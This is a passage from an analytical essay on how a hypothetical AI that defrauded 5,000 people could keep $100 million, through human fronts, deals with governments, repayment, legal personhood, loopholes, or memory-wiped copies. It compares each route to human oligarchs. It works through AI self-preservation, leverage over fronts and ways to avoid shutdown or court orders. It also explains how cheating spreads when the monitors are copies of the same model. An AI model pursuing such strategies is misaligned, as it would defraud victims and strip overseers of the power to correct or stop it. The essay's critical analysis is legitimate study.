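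According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Citigroup gives AI agents read-only access to accounts through approved providers, and Charles Schwab is building a similar connection. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has argued that a human should stay involved when money leaves an account.

These agents acted for known human customers whose money nobody suspected. The banks worried about who would pay for a transfer that went wrong. The AI in the invented case has no customer behind it, so a bank would have nobody to hold responsible. Yet the field experiments with shell companies found that banks hardly distinguished between risky and harmless corporate customers. The AI might therefore get an account through a company with an ordinary human name on the form, but it might lose the account as soon as it revealed that it was an AI.

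People might doubt that an AI is the kind of entity that can have a bank account. They have no such doubt about an oligarch, even if they object to what he did.

### A human or company as front

The most obvious route is to have a person own the data centre on paper, as human owners often do. But if that person stopped cooperating, the AI could not sue the way Boris Berezovsky did over the share of Sibneft he claimed.

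The AI would have some hold over its front. He would legally own the building, but the AI would have the keys to the money that pays for the building's electricity, and it would know what he had done. However, he would also legally own the machines the AI runs on, so he could switch it off, whereas the cement director's cousin could only shut the director out of the works.

The AI could spread the risk by using ten fronts with $10 million each. If each had a 5% chance of betraying it in any year, it would expect to have about $60 million left after ten years, ignoring any profit. But this assumes that each betrayal loses only the money that front holds. If any front could expose the whole arrangement, the chance that all ten stayed loyal would be 60% in the first year and less than 1% over ten years. An AI can manage more fronts at once than a human criminal could, but this doesn't make the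 fronts more loyal.

A company might serve the AI better if its human owners did not think of themselves as fronts. In the forum thread *(How) Could an AI become an independent economic agent?*, Mati_Roy (2020) asked whether an AI's money might one day belong to no human. One reply pointed to IKEA, most of whose stores belong to a group owned by a Dutch foundation, which has no owner in the usual sense. Another argued that an AI could be independent in practice without owning anything, because a company might have to let the AI handle its resources to stay competitive, even if nobody there understood its decisions.

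That seems the most realistic way for an AI to control a great deal of property in public view. But people would regard the company as the owner, and the company could replace the AI if a better one became available. The arrangement also wouldn't let the AI hold the stolen $100 million openly. If the AI moved the money into the company, the victims could sue the company, which is easier to find than the AI was.

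### A bargain with a state

The AI could look for a government that would tolerate it. Governments have protected rich people with doubtful pasts in return for money or obedience, as Vladimir Putin did under his pact with the oligarchs in 2000. Oligarchs bought allies with cash, but a hundred million dollars would not impress many governments, so the AI might do better to offer its work. A ruler who was short of engineers, or who wanted to break into his neighbours' computers, might provide a building and electricity in return. A government that already stole cryptocurrency would probably not object to the source of the AI's first money.

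But the government might be able to take what it was bargaining for. When the Russian state broke up Yukos, it got the oil wells but not Mikhail Khodorkovsky's skill in running the company. A government that copied the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, would get the AI's skill as well as the assets. The government could then alter the copy until it worked without conditions. An AI could try to avoid this by staying on machines outside the country, but it would still need someone else to protect those machines.

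Even a government that wanted to keep its bargain with an AI would find it hard to judge what the AI could do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a model in which humans must decide whether to halt an AI. Halting can leave both sides worse off, and a credible promise would avoid that loss. But if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, evaluations do not reveal how capable a given AI is, and concealing its ability does not show that an AI has bad aims. A host government might not know whether it was sheltering a useful fraudster or an AI that could later take over its ministries, and might switch it off to be safe.

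A pardon would do little for the AI because, unlike Changpeng Zhao, it has no criminal record to clear, no prison sentence to fear and no legal title to its gains. It would instead need the state to promise not to delete or alter it, which no human owner has had to ask for.

According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), an AI that could make such promises in return would need a persistent identity and enough autonomy for people to hold it responsible, and it would commit to reporting on its own conduct. The paper suggests that the more a system identifies as a being that keeps these commitments, the more resilient its tendency to keep them may become. That may be true of a system that people have watched from the start, but the AI in the invented case would have to persuade a government to trust it after 5,000 people had wrongly trusted it.

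Bargains with rulers also end when the rulers leave, as Yeltsin's backers discovered. An AI would face this more often because it does not grow old. At the 5% yearly risk of expropriation that leading Russian businessmen faced, an owner would have about an 8% chance of keeping its property for fifty years. The yearly risk might fall as the AI made itself harder to remove, though a new ruler could take that as a reason to act quickly.

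### Usefulness to the public

Owners have also tried to earn acceptance through good works, and the Russian managers in Timothy Frye's experiment judged owners less harshly when they had done such works. An AI might produce benefits faster than a steel company could. In the hypothetical case, it might run hospital scheduling for a whole region within a year, or find a new use for an old drug.

The AI could also pay the victims back. Suppose it earns another $300 million in three years and offers each of the 5,000 people $40,000, twice what they lost. This would cost it $200 million and leave it with $200 million. Most human swindlers have spent the money by the time anyone finds them, so they can't make such an offer. Victims who accepted a settlement would give up their claims, and some might speak well of the AI.

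This is probably the best case for any of the five routes, but it has two weaknesses. If the $300 million came from investing the stolen coins, the victims may already own the profit under some countries' laws, as the dispute over Zhimin Qian's bitcoin shows. In that case, the AI would be offering them half of their own money. Prosecutors would also object that a fraudster who can keep the profits by repaying his victims later has forced them to lend him money.

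Nobody seems to have repeated Frye's experiment with an AI as the factory's owner. A researcher could easily do this by telling some respondents that the owner was a businessman and others that it was an AI, while keeping the violations and good works the same. People might judge an AI less harshly because they did not envy it. They might also suspect that its gifts were manipulation, which would be reasonable if the AI could write every donor profile and answer every critic itself.

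Some AI researchers already treat that kind of campaign as a fault. One test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an AI that controls what content people see and could subtly shape public discussion to increase trust in AI and reduce support for regulating it. The correct answer is to run the system for its stated purpose and leave such decisions to democratic processes. People may think an oligarch vain or cunning for hiring publicists, but an AI that did the equivalent would give its host a reason to shut it down.

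People's dependence on the AI might protect it better than their gratitude. If hospitals relied on it, officials would hesitate to switch it off, because that would hurt patients. But when the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, people could still buy kerosene the next day. A court could likewise give the data centre to the victims and let the hospital service continue under new managers, perhaps with the same AI doing the work, so the AI would lose its fortune even though the service continued.

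### A change in the law

Legislators have made defective claims to property valid before, in New York after Jay Gould's visit to Albany and in Russia in 2026. Gould needed only one change in the law, but the AI would first need legal personhood and then a rule that let it keep what it had stolen.

*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a serious argument for the first change. It argues that people cannot expect an AI to share their values while they deny it the right to apply those values to itself. It says that if AIs are natural agents, they must have rights, including protection from any interference they do not consent to. AI companies will object that the systems are their property, and the paper replies that slave owners said the same about enslaved people. In the forum thread on AI independence, a commenter predicted in 2020 that people would campaign to emancipate AIs once they had become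 charismatic virtual friends and therapists. He warned that he was imagining such AIs magically dropped into the world of 2020. Several American states have since passed laws in the opposite direction.

Even if the argument succeeds, it settles only whether an AI may be somebody's property, not what the AI may own. A strong right against interference could still help a thief in practice. The victims in the invented case need the keys to the bitcoin, and a court might want experts to search the AI's memory for those keys. If nobody could inspect or alter the AI without its consent, it could keep control of the coins even after losing every argument about who owned them. A government that wanted to grant AIs rights could avoid this by making an exception for court orders, much as judges can order searches of people's homes.

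If the AI tried instead to wait out a limitation period, keeping its wrongdoing secret would often not help. In England, for example, the limitation period for a fraud claim starts only when the victim discovers the fraud or could reasonably have discovered it. The AI would have to let people find out what it had done and then survive the years in which they could sue.

It might also look for a loophole, such as the company without members that Shawn Bayern described. In another question in *Alignment Pretraining*, an AI finds a legal loophole that would let it acquire property and make contracts, which would make it extremely difficult for humans to modify or discontinue it. Gould could exploit a legislature's weaknesses without anyone doubting his right to own shares, but an AI that used such a loophole would confirm the fears behind the bans on AI personhood. Legislators could close the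 loophole, but they are slow, and an AI could act within hours. The main dispute might be whether a court would undo transactions the AI had completed before the law changed.

### A successor or copy that disowns the past

Families often become respectable in the second generation. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had not founded Standard Oil, and Seth Low had not sold opium. The public could accept the sons partly because they were different people and partly because the fathers eventually died.

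An AI has no heirs, but it can copy itself. Suppose the AI in the invented case makes a copy, removes the memory of the fraud from it, gives it the $100 million and then deletes itself. The successor announces that it has never cheated anybody, which is true as far as it can tell from its own memory.

The victims could easily answer the successor's claim in court, because the successor, like an heir, paid nothing for the money. It could try to pose as a good-faith buyer, but it has nothing to pay with except the disputed money.

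The public might be easier to persuade, since an AI that deletes itself seems to have carried out its own death sentence. Whether deletion is a punishment depends on what the AI wanted. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI's goals need not belong to one model, or to one running copy of it. If the first AI wanted the data centre to pursue a goal that its successor shares, it lost nothing by being deleted. A human father may care deeply about his children's future, but he usually wants to stay alive too. Outsiders also couldn't be sure that the AI had not kept another copy somewhere.

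If disowning a crime requires almost no sacrifice, people have good reason to ignore the disavowal. An AI could go through a hundred generations in a week, but it can't speed up the passing of human generations, so the victims would still be alive and still short of $20,000 each. When Riverside Church opened, 25 years after the quarrel over Rockefeller's gift to the missions, many of the people who had argued about the gift were dead.

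The opposite policy, treating all copies of a model as one offender, would also be unfair. Thousands of copies might be answering letters and writing software for honest firms when one of them committed the fraud. Blaming them all would give those firms a reason to look for the thief and report it, which could be useful, but it would also punish them merely for choosing the same supplier.

An AI's copies could also break its bargains. Suppose the AI promises a government 20% of its resources every year, and its copies carry on the business. A copy that breaks the promise keeps the 20%. In the model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, cheating spreads among the copies if the expected penalty is smaller than what a cheat saves. If monitors catch half of the cheats and take 80% of what each one has, the expected penalty is 40% of a cheat's resources, which is more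 than the 20% it saves, so cheating dies out.

But the monitors may be AIs from the same population, in which case the chance of catching a cheat falls as cheating spreads. With these invented numbers, once half the copies cheat, the monitors catch only a quarter of the cheats, and the expected penalty drops to 20%. Beyond that point cheating is profitable, and cheats displace the honest copies. A government that had made an honest bargain with the first AI could find a few years later that most of the copies it dealt with did not consider themselves bound by it. Human monitors would avoid this tipping point if they could keep up with the work.

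A successor might have a better claim to be a different agent if engineers had retrained it until it would have refused to commit the fraud. Such a system would presumably also return the money, and so lose its data centre. It could start again with honest earnings, but it would need a bank that accepted it as a customer.
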